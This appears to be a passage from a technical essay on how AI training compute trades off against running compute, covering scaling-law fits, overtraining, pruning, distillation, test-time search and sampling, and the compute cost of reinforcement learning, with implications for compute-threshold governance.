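When k = 1, this is the 2022 formula. The best fits to the two main sets of training runs had k between 0.31 and 0.45. For any k below 1, a larger model gains more from extra text. The best split depends only on A, B, α and β, but letting k vary changes the fitted values of these constants, which can move the best split a long way.

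One of the two sets is Farseer, 404 training runs that another group had published. When both formulas are fitted to these runs, the best number of tokens per parameter falls with training compute C under the new formula, as C^−0.11, and rises slightly under the 2022 formula, as C^0.03. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new formula gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter and the 2022 formula gives about 380. A model built to the new formula would take three to four times as much compute per token to run as one built to the 2022 formula.

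Videau and colleagues also estimated the best split directly from the slopes of the measured errors, and tokens per parameter fell slightly faster, so the fall isn't just a product of the new formula. But the constants for their own set of 134 runs, SK-Grid, imply that tokens per parameter should rise with compute. They conclude that the direction depends on the data and the model design, and they warn that learning rate and batch size can shift it too. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best models at large budgets might be smaller than their straight line implied, which would mean more tokens per parameter.

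The new formula's advantage is also uneven when predicting runs far beyond those used to fit it. On the furthest Farseer runs, its average error was 2.3%, hardly better than the old formula's 2.5%. On the furthest SK-Grid runs, its average error was 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the old formula.

| Fit | Largest run or budget behind it (FLOP) | Furthest projection (FLOP) | Exponent a | Rise in running compute per tenfold rise in training compute |
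|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | about 1.2 × 10²¹ | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.73 | 5.4 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, valleys | 3 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 0.49 | 3.1 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, formula | about 1.3 × 10²² | 8.6 × 10²⁸ | 0.46 | 2.9 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.56 | 3.6 times |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid | 9.9 × 10²⁰ | about 10²² | 0.46 | 2.9 times |

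(The exponents for Videau and colleagues are calculated from their fitted constants.) They describe the projection to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as one order of magnitude beyond the data. But the model sizes and token counts they list imply that no Farseer run used more than about 7 × 10²² FLOP, so the gap is at least 2.5 orders of magnitude.

In all these fits except the 2020 law, running compute rises by a factor of about 3 to 3.6 for each tenfold rise in training compute, so it grows roughly as the square root of training compute. The number of tokens per parameter at a particular large budget is much less certain, with estimates as far apart as 20 and 380.

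The choice of architecture matters less than one might expect. Beck and colleagues repeated the valley experiment with training texts of 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. With longer texts, the best Transformer (the standard design, with attention) was smaller because attention used more of the budget, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size. A rule for predicting parameter count therefore needs different constants for different designs and text lengths.

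A rule about compute is more reliable. In both designs, running a model takes about C / 3D of compute per token, where C is the training compute and D is the number of training tokens. D was similar for the best models of each design, so at a given training compute budget they should take similar amounts of compute per token to run, at least on texts as long as the ones they trained on.

### What happens when text runs short

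All of this assumes developers can find more text whenever they want to train a larger model. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a 1-trillion-parameter model needs 20 trillion tokens, somewhat less than Reflection used for Beam, and a 10-trillion-parameter model needs 200 trillion. Judging by how many times Chinchilla was trained on each source, Hoffmann and colleagues' own collection contained only about 2.4 trillion tokens, enough to train a 120-billion-parameter model with 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

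Suppose, for illustration, that usable text runs out at 100 trillion tokens. The square-root relation can then hold only up to 5 trillion parameters, or 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute. Beyond that, a developer who uses each text only once can spend extra compute only on more parameters. Training compute is then 6N × 10¹⁴, so a model trained with ten times the compute also takes ten times the compute to run. At 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute, the model would take 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per token to run, about 1.8 times as much as under the square-root relation. At 10²⁹ FLOP, it would take almost six times as much as under that relation.

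Repeating text is the obvious alternative. If repeated text taught a model as much as new text, D could keep rising and the square-root relation would still hold. Repeated text probably teaches less, at least after enough repeats. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with limited text, a model eight times as large needed about five times as much distinct text to avoid a penalty from overfitting, which is when a model learns chance details of its training text. If repeats do teach less, the relation would lie somewhere between the square root and simple proportion, depending on how quickly repeats lose their value. Videau and colleagues mention work by Muennighoff and colleagues that extends the 2022 formula to repeated text by converting repeated tokens into an effective number of tokens.

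Developers may also decide that the larger model isn't worth training. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, increasing a model from 10 trillion to 100 trillion parameters while training on the same text would lower the error by less than 0.01. The formula is unreliable for models this large, but if the gain is close to that small, a shortage of text is more likely to stop models from growing than to make them ten times as expensive to run.

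## How far can extra training replace running cost, and the reverse?

The square-root relation applies to developers who want the lowest error from a fixed amount of training compute. A developer who expects heavy use can instead train a smaller model for longer, and one who is short of training compute can run a weaker model for longer on each task. Many combinations of training and running compute give the same ability. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect each technique to cut one kind of compute about tenfold while raising the other somewhat more than tenfold. Some techniques save less, and a few tasks may allow much larger savings.

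### Training a smaller model for longer

Overtraining a model means training it on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size, so that a small model can match a larger one. The corrected formula from *Chinchilla Scaling* gives an estimate of how much extra text this takes:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the second term is 0.0815 and the third is 0.0752, so the error is 1.974. Halving the number of parameters raises the second term to 0.1037. To keep the error at 1.974, the third term has to fall to 0.0530, which takes 3.65 trillion tokens, or 2.6 times as many as before. With half the parameters and 2.6 times the tokens, training takes 1.3 times as much compute, and running the model takes half as much per token.

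The same calculation for other sizes gives the following, with both kinds of compute relative to Chinchilla's:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Running compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 52.5 billion | 1.95 trillion | 37 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 5.2 | 0.25 |
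| 14 billion | 137 trillion | 9,800 | 20 | 0.2 |
| below 10.7 billion | no amount is enough | | | |

Making a model slightly smaller than the compute-optimal size barely raises the training compute needed for the same performance, but it reduces running compute in proportion to the cut in size. The 35-billion-parameter model uses 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP per token, so it makes up for its extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training after about 2.5 trillion tokens. If 300 million people each send it one 1,000-token query a day, that takes between eight and nine days.

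(The constants printed in the 2022 paper would give a different answer, in which halving the model's size lowers training compute by 16%. They come from a fitting procedure that stopped too early, and rounding made them worse. They imply that Chinchilla had far too little text for its size, so almost any smaller model looks like an improvement.)

How far to go depends on how much the model will run. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, treat this as a problem of minimising total compute. For a given error, they look for the N and D that make

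6ND + 2N × D_inf

as small as possible, where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will read and write over its lifetime. The developer has to guess D_inf before training starts. Someone who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use should train a 7-billion-parameter model on more text, which saves 17% of the total. With the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the text, and the saving is 28%.

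The size of these savings depends on the 2022 constants, but the conclusion holds without them. With the corrected constants and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, switching to 7 billion parameters saves about 28% instead of 17%, because training is then a smaller part of the total and a cut in running compute matters more.

### How far overtraining can go

All this assumes that small models keep learning from far more text than researchers normally give them. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly stayed below 100 tokens per parameter, so Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The error was still falling at the end of the longest runs, although only the 150-million-parameter model went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter.

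However, it fell more slowly than the usual formula predicts. When the researchers fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much the longer runs would gain from their extra text. The half-size Chinchilla, at 104 tokens per parameter, is at the edge of the range that earlier experiments covered, so the 30% figure seems reasonable. But the smaller models in the table probably need more training compute than the formula implies.

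The formula also sets a minimum model size for any given error. However much text a model with N parameters trains on, its error can't fall below 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478, and for a model with fewer than 10.7 billion parameters this floor is above Chinchilla's error. Overtraining can cut running compute by at most a factor of six or seven compared with a compute-optimal model of the same performance. Villalobos and Atkinson give an example in which an overtrained model matches Chinchilla's performance with a tenth of the running compute, for 100 times the training compute, but by the corrected formula no amount of training would achieve that reduction.

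Sardana and colleagues found no evidence for such a minimum, because the error in their experiments never levelled off, but their experiments couldn't have ruled one out. According to the corrected formula, the error of a 150-million-parameter model still falls by about 0.1 between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, even though it is approaching a floor. A model can therefore keep improving with more training and still never match a larger one.

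Developers have used much of the available range. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1 trillion tokens, the Llama 2 model of the same size on 2 trillion, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which raised the ratio from 143 tokens per parameter to 1,875. Developers have tended to train larger models closer to the optimum. In Epoch AI's data, two models from 2024, Qwen2-72B and Nemotron-4 340B, have ratios of 96 and 26. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that, across models with publicly available parameters, training tokens per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 and that recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

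Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, measured the trend differently, by dividing each model's active parameters by the compute-optimal number for its training compute. He found that this ratio falls to 0.58 times its previous value each year. With the same training compute, a model with 0.58 times the parameters can be trained on 1.7 times the tokens, so tokens per parameter rise about threefold a year. This agrees with Epoch AI's figure, though some of his data came from Epoch AI.

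### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes parameters from a trained network. In the version that Villalobos and Atkinson analysed, the developer trains a network, deletes the 20% of parameters closest to zero, resets the others to their starting values, and trains again. Each round takes 80% as much compute as the one before, so n rounds take (1 − 0.8^n) / 0.2 times as much as the first. About ten rounds leave a tenth of the parameters and take 4.5 times as much compute as a single training run.

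In the largest networks Villalobos and Atkinson had data for, pruning to a tenth of the size did not reduce performance. That saves much more running compute for a given amount of extra training than overtraining does, but the networks were image classifiers that are small by today's standards, and Villalobos and Atkinson suspect that the largest were overfitting and had more parameters than they needed. They also doubt that the savings from pruning and overtraining add up, since both make the model smaller.

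In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The student is cheap to run, and its own training may be cheap too, but neither figure includes the teacher. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a model of Chinchilla's size write a trillion tokens and trains a 7-billion-parameter student on them:

- Training the student takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP.
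- Writing the text takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, because every token needs a forward pass through the teacher.
- Training the teacher took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The total is 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, 18 times the student's training compute. A forecaster who applied 6ND to the student would miss nearly all of it. Generating the text alone takes more compute than training the student on it whenever the teacher has more than three times the student's active parameters.

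The total should include the compute used to build the teacher when the developer is the first to reach a given level of ability, because that developer has to build the teacher as well. A developer who already has a teacher doesn't need to train it again, and can use it for many students. It is often hard for outsiders to tell how much a teacher contributed to a model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of an earlier model, o1.

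### Running longer to save training

Running compute can also replace training compute. A weaker model can match a stronger one by using more test-time compute, which is extra running compute used on a single task to get a better answer.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off for Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of a board. His programs used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program explores a tree of possible continuations and runs the network once for every position, or node, in the tree. A larger tree takes proportionally more compute and usually leads to a better move. The size of the tree can be changed after training, so Jones could train a network with 64 nodes and test it with anything from 1 to 512.

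He trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and rated them by having them play each other. On a nine-by-nine board, a program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute. Further training can't reduce test-time compute once the search tree is down to one node, because the program has to run the network at least once.

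Jones was surprised that training compute and test-time compute could replace each other so easily, because running the network for one move takes far less compute than training it. His explanation is that search at test time only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. A program that will play only a few games may therefore need much less compute overall with less training and more search.

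However, the trade-off between training and running compute depends on how well the program plays. Villalobos and Atkinson extended Jones's experiments and found that for weak programs, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 took about 40 times as much running compute. Near perfect play, cutting it by a factor of 40 took only about 13 times as much, because larger networks couldn't get much closer to perfect play without a larger search tree. At perfect play, only one combination of training and running compute was efficient, so one could no longer be traded for the other.

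Language models can use a simpler method, repeated sampling, in which the model attempts a task many times and something else picks out a good attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A stronger model that solves it 10% of the time has nearly the same chance (65%) in 10 attempts. The better choice depends on how much less compute the weaker model takes to train and run, and on whether anyone can recognise the right answer among its 100 attempts.

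Villalobos and Atkinson used published results for AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, to estimate how much extra running compute can make up for less training compute. When the system could submit only ten of its programs for each problem, cutting training compute tenfold required about 28 times as much running compute. When automatic tests could check every program, the two could be traded over a far wider range.

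Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in late 2024, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that on some science and mathematics tests this improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Ord says that ten times the running compute improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. He takes this figure from Villalobos and Atkinson, so it isn't separate evidence. They wrote before reasoning models existed and had too little data on chains of thought to estimate a rate for them. Reasoning models also need extra training through reinforcement learning, which a comparison of running compute leaves out.

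### The tradeoff table, and why the curves bend

Villalobos and Atkinson summarise the usable range of each technique in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

| Technique | Measured on | Range in training compute | Range in running compute | As models get larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Language | 1.2 | 0.7 | No change |
| Pruning | Images | about 1 | about 1 | Grows slightly |
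| Tree search | Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | Shrinks to zero near perfect play |
| Repeated sampling, costly to check | Programming | 1 | 1.45 | No change |
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check | Programming | 3 | 6 | Grows |

The overtraining row uses the 2022 constants, but correcting them changes the result fairly little. With the corrected formula, cutting running compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five) takes about 1.3 orders of magnitude more training compute (a factor of 20).

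The last row deserves much less confidence. Villalobos and Atkinson got six orders of magnitude by extending their curve over twice the range of the data. The accuracy of a system called Minerva on an easier set of mathematics problems stopped rising after enough samples, even with every answer checked. Villalobos and Atkinson think the same could happen with programming, and they have low confidence in the row themselves. They also expect few economically important tasks to have answers that are so easy to check, and suggest hacking and chip design as examples of those that do.

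On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and running compute on the vertical axis, the combinations that give the same ability form an L-shaped curve with a rounded corner. Along the upright part, training compute is near its minimum, and a small further cut would require an enormous increase in running compute. Along the flat part, running compute is near its minimum, and extra training hardly reduces it. Trading one kind of compute for the other is useful around the corner.

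In the formula for the error, the term for model size grows as the model shrinks, so the term for text must fall to keep the total the same. The exchange rate therefore worsens steadily, bending the curve, until the model reaches its minimum size. At half of Chinchilla's size, cutting running compute by a further 1% takes about 0.9% more training compute. At a quarter of its size, it takes about 4% more. Villalobos and Atkinson count a stretch of the curve as usable as long as this rate is better than 6 to 1.

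Developers can get a wider range by combining techniques. In Hex, varying the sizes of both the network and the tree gave a range close to the sum of the two separate ranges. Villalobos and Atkinson think this is unusually favourable. In general they expect a combination to save less than the total of what each technique saves alone, and about two or three orders of magnitude at most unless answers are easy to check. Tree search and repeated sampling probably don't combine well at all, because both work by running the model many times. How a developer balances training compute against running compute depends mostly on how the model will be used. A company with millions of customers has a strong reason to keep running compute low, but for its own research it can run the same model for much longer on each task and get better results than its customers do.

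### Planning for training and repeated sampling together

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) find that overtraining and repeated sampling work well together, even though overtraining lowers running compute and repeated sampling raises it. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so it can make more attempts with the same running compute. Developers who plan to use repeated sampling should therefore train smaller models for longer than developers who don't.

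The researchers add a term for the number of attempts, k, to the usual formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

Here L measures how far the model is from giving at least one right answer in k attempts. Training has one fixed budget, 6ND, and running has another, 2Nk. With the running budget fixed, a model with half the parameters gets twice as many attempts, so the last term favours small models. Under a second method, which predicts accuracy directly, the best model size is even smaller.

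They fitted both methods to 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 heavily overtrained ones that they trained for the purpose. Then they compared the best overtrained model with the best of the conventionally trained models on eight tasks. Each had the same training compute (2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and the same running compute (2 × 10⁹ FLOP, enough for one attempt by the largest model or 27 by one with 37 million parameters). The overtrained model won on all eight. These are five of the results:

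| Task | Best overtrained model | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million parameters) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| LAMBADA (completing a passage) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

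The comparison probably overstates the benefit of overtraining somewhat. In five of the eight tasks, the overtrained models were compared with 901-million-parameter models. By the 6ND rule, a model of that size with this much training compute was trained on only about 5 tokens per parameter, far fewer than 20. Several of the scores are also so close to zero that a fivefold difference matters little in practice. After further training on the task itself, scores were higher and the overtrained models still did better, but in one case by only 67% to 58%.

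A larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to models people use. Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 400,000 times the training compute of their largest runs. They also count a task as solved if any attempt is correct, but their running budget includes no compute for identifying which one.

Their first formula also implies, perhaps wrongly, that extra attempts lower L by the same amount however well trained the model is, because it adds the terms up. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) mathematically analyses a much simpler kind of model and finds that more training makes the failure rate fall faster with each additional attempt, up to a limit that depends on how hard the problems are. He advises putting compute into training until that limit is near, and only then into more attempts. If this carries over to language models, a developer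 who cuts training too far also loses some of the benefit of running the model longer.

### What benchmark scores show

Ruiloba Portilla tested the trade-off between training and running compute on companies' released models. He did the work for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If a model below the limit could match a much larger one just by running longer, the ban would achieve less than its supporters hope.

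He combined published benchmark results with estimates of each model's training compute, sorted the models into bands by training compute, and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. Models with more training compute scored higher at every level of token use. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the band at about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while the band with a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million.

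Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of running compute for one of training, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Token counts also don't measure compute directly. If running compute per token grows as the square root of training compute, the models in the lower band use about a third as much compute per token, so running compute increases only about 4.5-fold. The bands also contain different models from different years, so some of the gap may reflect better training methods or the arrival of reasoning models. The result fits the rule of thumb of roughly a factor of ten each way, but it isn't enough to establish the exchange rate.

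Gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day, offer a cleaner comparison. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. It scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model tended to benefit more on the harder tests, as Levi's analysis would predict, although each of these rates comes from just two settings per model. Letting both models run longer on a test like SciCode widens the gap between them, so on hard tasks running compute is a poor substitute for training compute.

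### Where the exchange fails

A model can't recall a fact it never learned, however long it runs. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore exclude from their rule of thumb tasks that need specific factual knowledge or narrow skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. The "simple knowledge" result from Roberts and colleagues, in which a model with 84 million parameters beat one with 901 million, isn't a good counterexample, because the small model had about 12 attempts at each question and needed only one correct guess. A user who wanted to know the answer would have had no way to choose among the 12 candidates.

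The same difficulty arises whenever nobody can check answers easily. Developers then often use a second language model as a judge, and the benefit of more attempts depends on how good the judge is. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses this in a simple statistical model. More attempts always help if the judge's scoring is close to the truth, but with a poor judge, going beyond the best number of attempts can make the final answer worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the judge scores highly. The same pattern appeared when small language models solved school mathematics problems and another model judged the answers. In the paper's analysis, the advantage of extra attempts over extra training data also shrinks as tasks get harder.

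Even with perfect checking, the gains from more attempts eventually run out. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success on half the problems in a set and a one-in-a-million chance on the other half. With 1,000 attempts at each problem, the model solves almost exactly half the set, and with 10,000 it solves only about half a percentage point more. Real sets of problems have a smoother spread of difficulty, so the curve flattens more gradually. According to Ord, it usually plateaus after a few orders of magnitude of extra running compute.

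Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns from using more tokens among models from every half-year he examined, although newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. He thinks the diminishing returns slightly weaken Ord's worry that running longer could make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as capable as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, but he warns against dismissing the effect. His data cover only single runs of each benchmark and exclude repeated sampling with a reliable checker, the only technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson's curves show a thousandfold reduction in training compute.

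## How does reinforcement learning change the relation?

The rule that training takes 3D times as much compute as running the model on one token applies when the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material by attempting tasks, so developers have to run it in the usual way, one token at a time, before they can update it. The ratio of training to running compute then depends on D, on how many tokens the model generates during training, and on how many of those tokens are used in updates.

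### One step of reinforcement learning

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming problems. Each step went as follows:

1. The model made 16 attempts, called rollouts, at each of 256 problems, which gave 4,096 rollouts.
2. A program checked each answer or ran tests on the code, and gave 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. (A smaller part of the score depended on length.)
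3. The software compared each rollout with the others for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 were correct, the average was 0.25, so the correct ones were 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below.
4. Forward and backward passes over the rollouts produced eight updates, which made the tokens in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely.

Prime Intellect kept generating rollouts while it updated the model and sent out the new version, so each set of rollouts came from a version at least two steps old. It discarded groups in which all 16 attempts at a problem failed or all succeeded, because each attempt's score then equals the group average and the model can't learn from the comparison. It kept generating until it had a full batch of useful groups.

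### How the arithmetic divides

Generating a token takes 2N FLOP, and using it in an update takes another 6N. If a fraction f of the generated tokens goes into one update each, reinforcement learning takes (2 + 6f)N FLOP per generated token, and generation accounts for

1 / (1 + 3f)

of the arithmetic. That is a quarter if the developer uses every token and 77% if the developer uses a tenth of them. For a model pretrained on D tokens that then generates G tokens in reinforcement learning, training compute divided by running compute per token is 3D + (1 + 3f)G. The number of parameters still cancels out.

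How much the developer has to discard depends on how hard the problems are. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that 16 rollouts all get the same score is p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶. With rollouts of equal length, this gives:

| Chance of solving the problem | Share of groups kept | Generation's share of arithmetic | FLOP per token kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% | 25% | 8N |
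| 10% | 81% | 29% | 8.5N |
| 1% | 15% | 69% | 19N |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 95% | 132N |

Pretraining takes 6N per token, so reinforcement learning on problems of medium difficulty takes only about a third more compute per token kept, while very hard problems take over 20 times as much. Very easy problems are just as wasteful, since a 99% success rate produces as few mixed groups as a 1% rate. Developers therefore choose problems carefully. In a preliminary experiment by Jaghouar and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model barely improved when trained on a full set of mathematics problems, but improved significantly when trained on those it had initially solved in one to four of eight attempts.

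In the main INTELLECT-2 runs, generation took about 4.5 times as much compute as the updates, or 82% of the total. By the formula, that would mean about 7% of generated tokens went into an update. The true share may be closer to 4%, because these updates probably took about 10N operations per token instead of 6N. The training machines ran an extra forward pass to recalculate each token's probability, and they recalculated intermediate values instead of storing them.

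Programs that search before they act can use even more compute for generation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a round of training in which AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played 25,000 games against itself and ran its network thousands of times to choose each move. If a move takes 1,000 forward passes and provides one training example, generation takes 2,000N FLOP and the update takes 6N, so generation accounts for 99.7% of the arithmetic.

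Generation can take up a larger share of machine time than of arithmetic, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Suppose, for illustration, that utilisation is 5% during generation and 30% during updates. If the developer trains on every generated token, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but two thirds of the machine time.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes runs with that division, in which 16 of 24 chips generated rollouts and 8 did the updates. *Part II* (2025) describes a training system called ROLL Flash, which by default used equal numbers of chips for each, with rollouts averaging 2,000 or 11,000 tokens depending on the model. These chip allocations don't show how much arithmetic each side did, but together with INTELLECT-2 they suggest that generation usually takes at least half of the resources,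 however one measures them.

### How little one score reveals

A score of 0 or 1 is very little information to get from thousands of tokens of work. It doesn't reveal which of those tokens mattered, so an update also reinforces the mistakes in a rollout that happened to reach the right answer. Partial credit would provide more information, but Prime Intellect gave none for passing only some of a problem's tests, because a model might learn to exploit them, for example by memorising the public ones. (Cotra's forecasting framework has a term, effective horizon length, for how long a model must run to get one useful learning signal.)

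Toby Ord quantifies this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A partly trained model can already predict much of that information, so Ord estimates that each pretraining token provides about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score provides at most 1 bit for the entire rollout.

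DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. Ord therefore estimates that reinforcement learning on long reasoning yields less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. For research engineering tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses that a rollout needs a million tokens.

Counting the compute used for generation makes the gap slightly larger. Pretraining provides 3 bits for 6N FLOP, while a 10,000-token rollout provides at most 1 bit for 80,000N FLOP, even if the developer discards nothing. Pretraining therefore provides about 40,000 times as much information per FLOP. With a million tokens per rollout, the factor is 4 million. The score provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, and at a 1% success rate it provides an average of 0.08 bits.

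These numbers are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and Ord warns that actual learning may not follow them. He adds that some bits are worth much more than others, and that those recording the exact wording of a hasty internet comment have little value. His best guess is that reinforcement learning can still make a model very good at the tasks it trains on, but that the shortage of information will limit how many other abilities it gains.

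*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, accepts Ord's count of the bits but argues that nearly all the information in pretraining is irrelevant to any particular task, whereas a pass-or-fail score is entirely about the task. Its best evidence is a comparison with ordinary training on a model's own successful rollouts. That method gets an error signal from every token, so by Ord's count it should do far better than reinforcement learning, but the essay says it does worse. The essay also says that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps.

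The essay gives no measurements for either claim, and gains aren't always that large. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and scored 78.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, up only slightly from QwQ-32B's 76.6%. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to convert bits directly into training compute. A model that needs only a small change to succeed at a task may need very few bits, because pretraining has already supplied the rest.

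In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark scores instead of counting bits. He estimates that increasing reinforcement learning compute about 10,000-fold gives the same gain as increasing the compute used to run the model 100-fold. He bases this mainly on OpenAI's charts for o1. On AIME problems, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a 100-fold increase in the compute used to run the model raised it from about 20% to 80%.

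Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that these slopes come from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It also cites much smaller experiments in which a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope. I expect the direction of Ord's estimate to hold up better than the factor of 10,000.

### AlphaStar and GPT-1

Reinforcement learning took far more compute when it had to supply most of a system's abilities. In his report on how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to all of it, Tom Davidson compared AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, with GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Both had a little under 120 million parameters, but GPT-1 took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and AlphaStar about 2 × 10²³, or 20,000 times as much.

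If a forward pass takes 2N FLOP in both systems, training GPT-1 took as much compute as about 40 billion forward passes, and training AlphaStar took as much as about 850 trillion. A forecaster who knew only how much compute each system takes to run could not have predicted this difference.

However, the training method doesn't explain the whole gap in training compute, because GPT-1 had very little training by later standards. Sardana and colleagues trained a language model of 150 million parameters on 10,000 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. AlphaStar took only about 150 times as much as that, so roughly half of the four orders of magnitude between AlphaStar and GPT-1 come from how briefly OpenAI trained GPT-1. The systems also learned different things, and nobody can say what level of language ability is equivalent to playing StarCraft well. The comparison shows that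 models that take equal compute to run can take very different amounts to train, but it doesn't provide a multiplier for reinforcement learning on a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens of text.

### Reinforcement learning's share of frontier training

For most language models, reinforcement learning used to take too little compute to affect the training total. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is all training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. That changed around September 2024 with the methods behind reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

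Epoch AI gives the example of a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, but could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. It thinks this is why GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Doing the same post-training on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, training tasks and time, and competitors were already ahead in programming. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by the news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as "a big disaster".

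The comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

Savings of this kind are temporary. When post-training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, tripling it adds about 2% to the total, but once the two are equal, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this type of post-training tenfold every four months, which would bring it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI expected that pace to last not much more than a year, and expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

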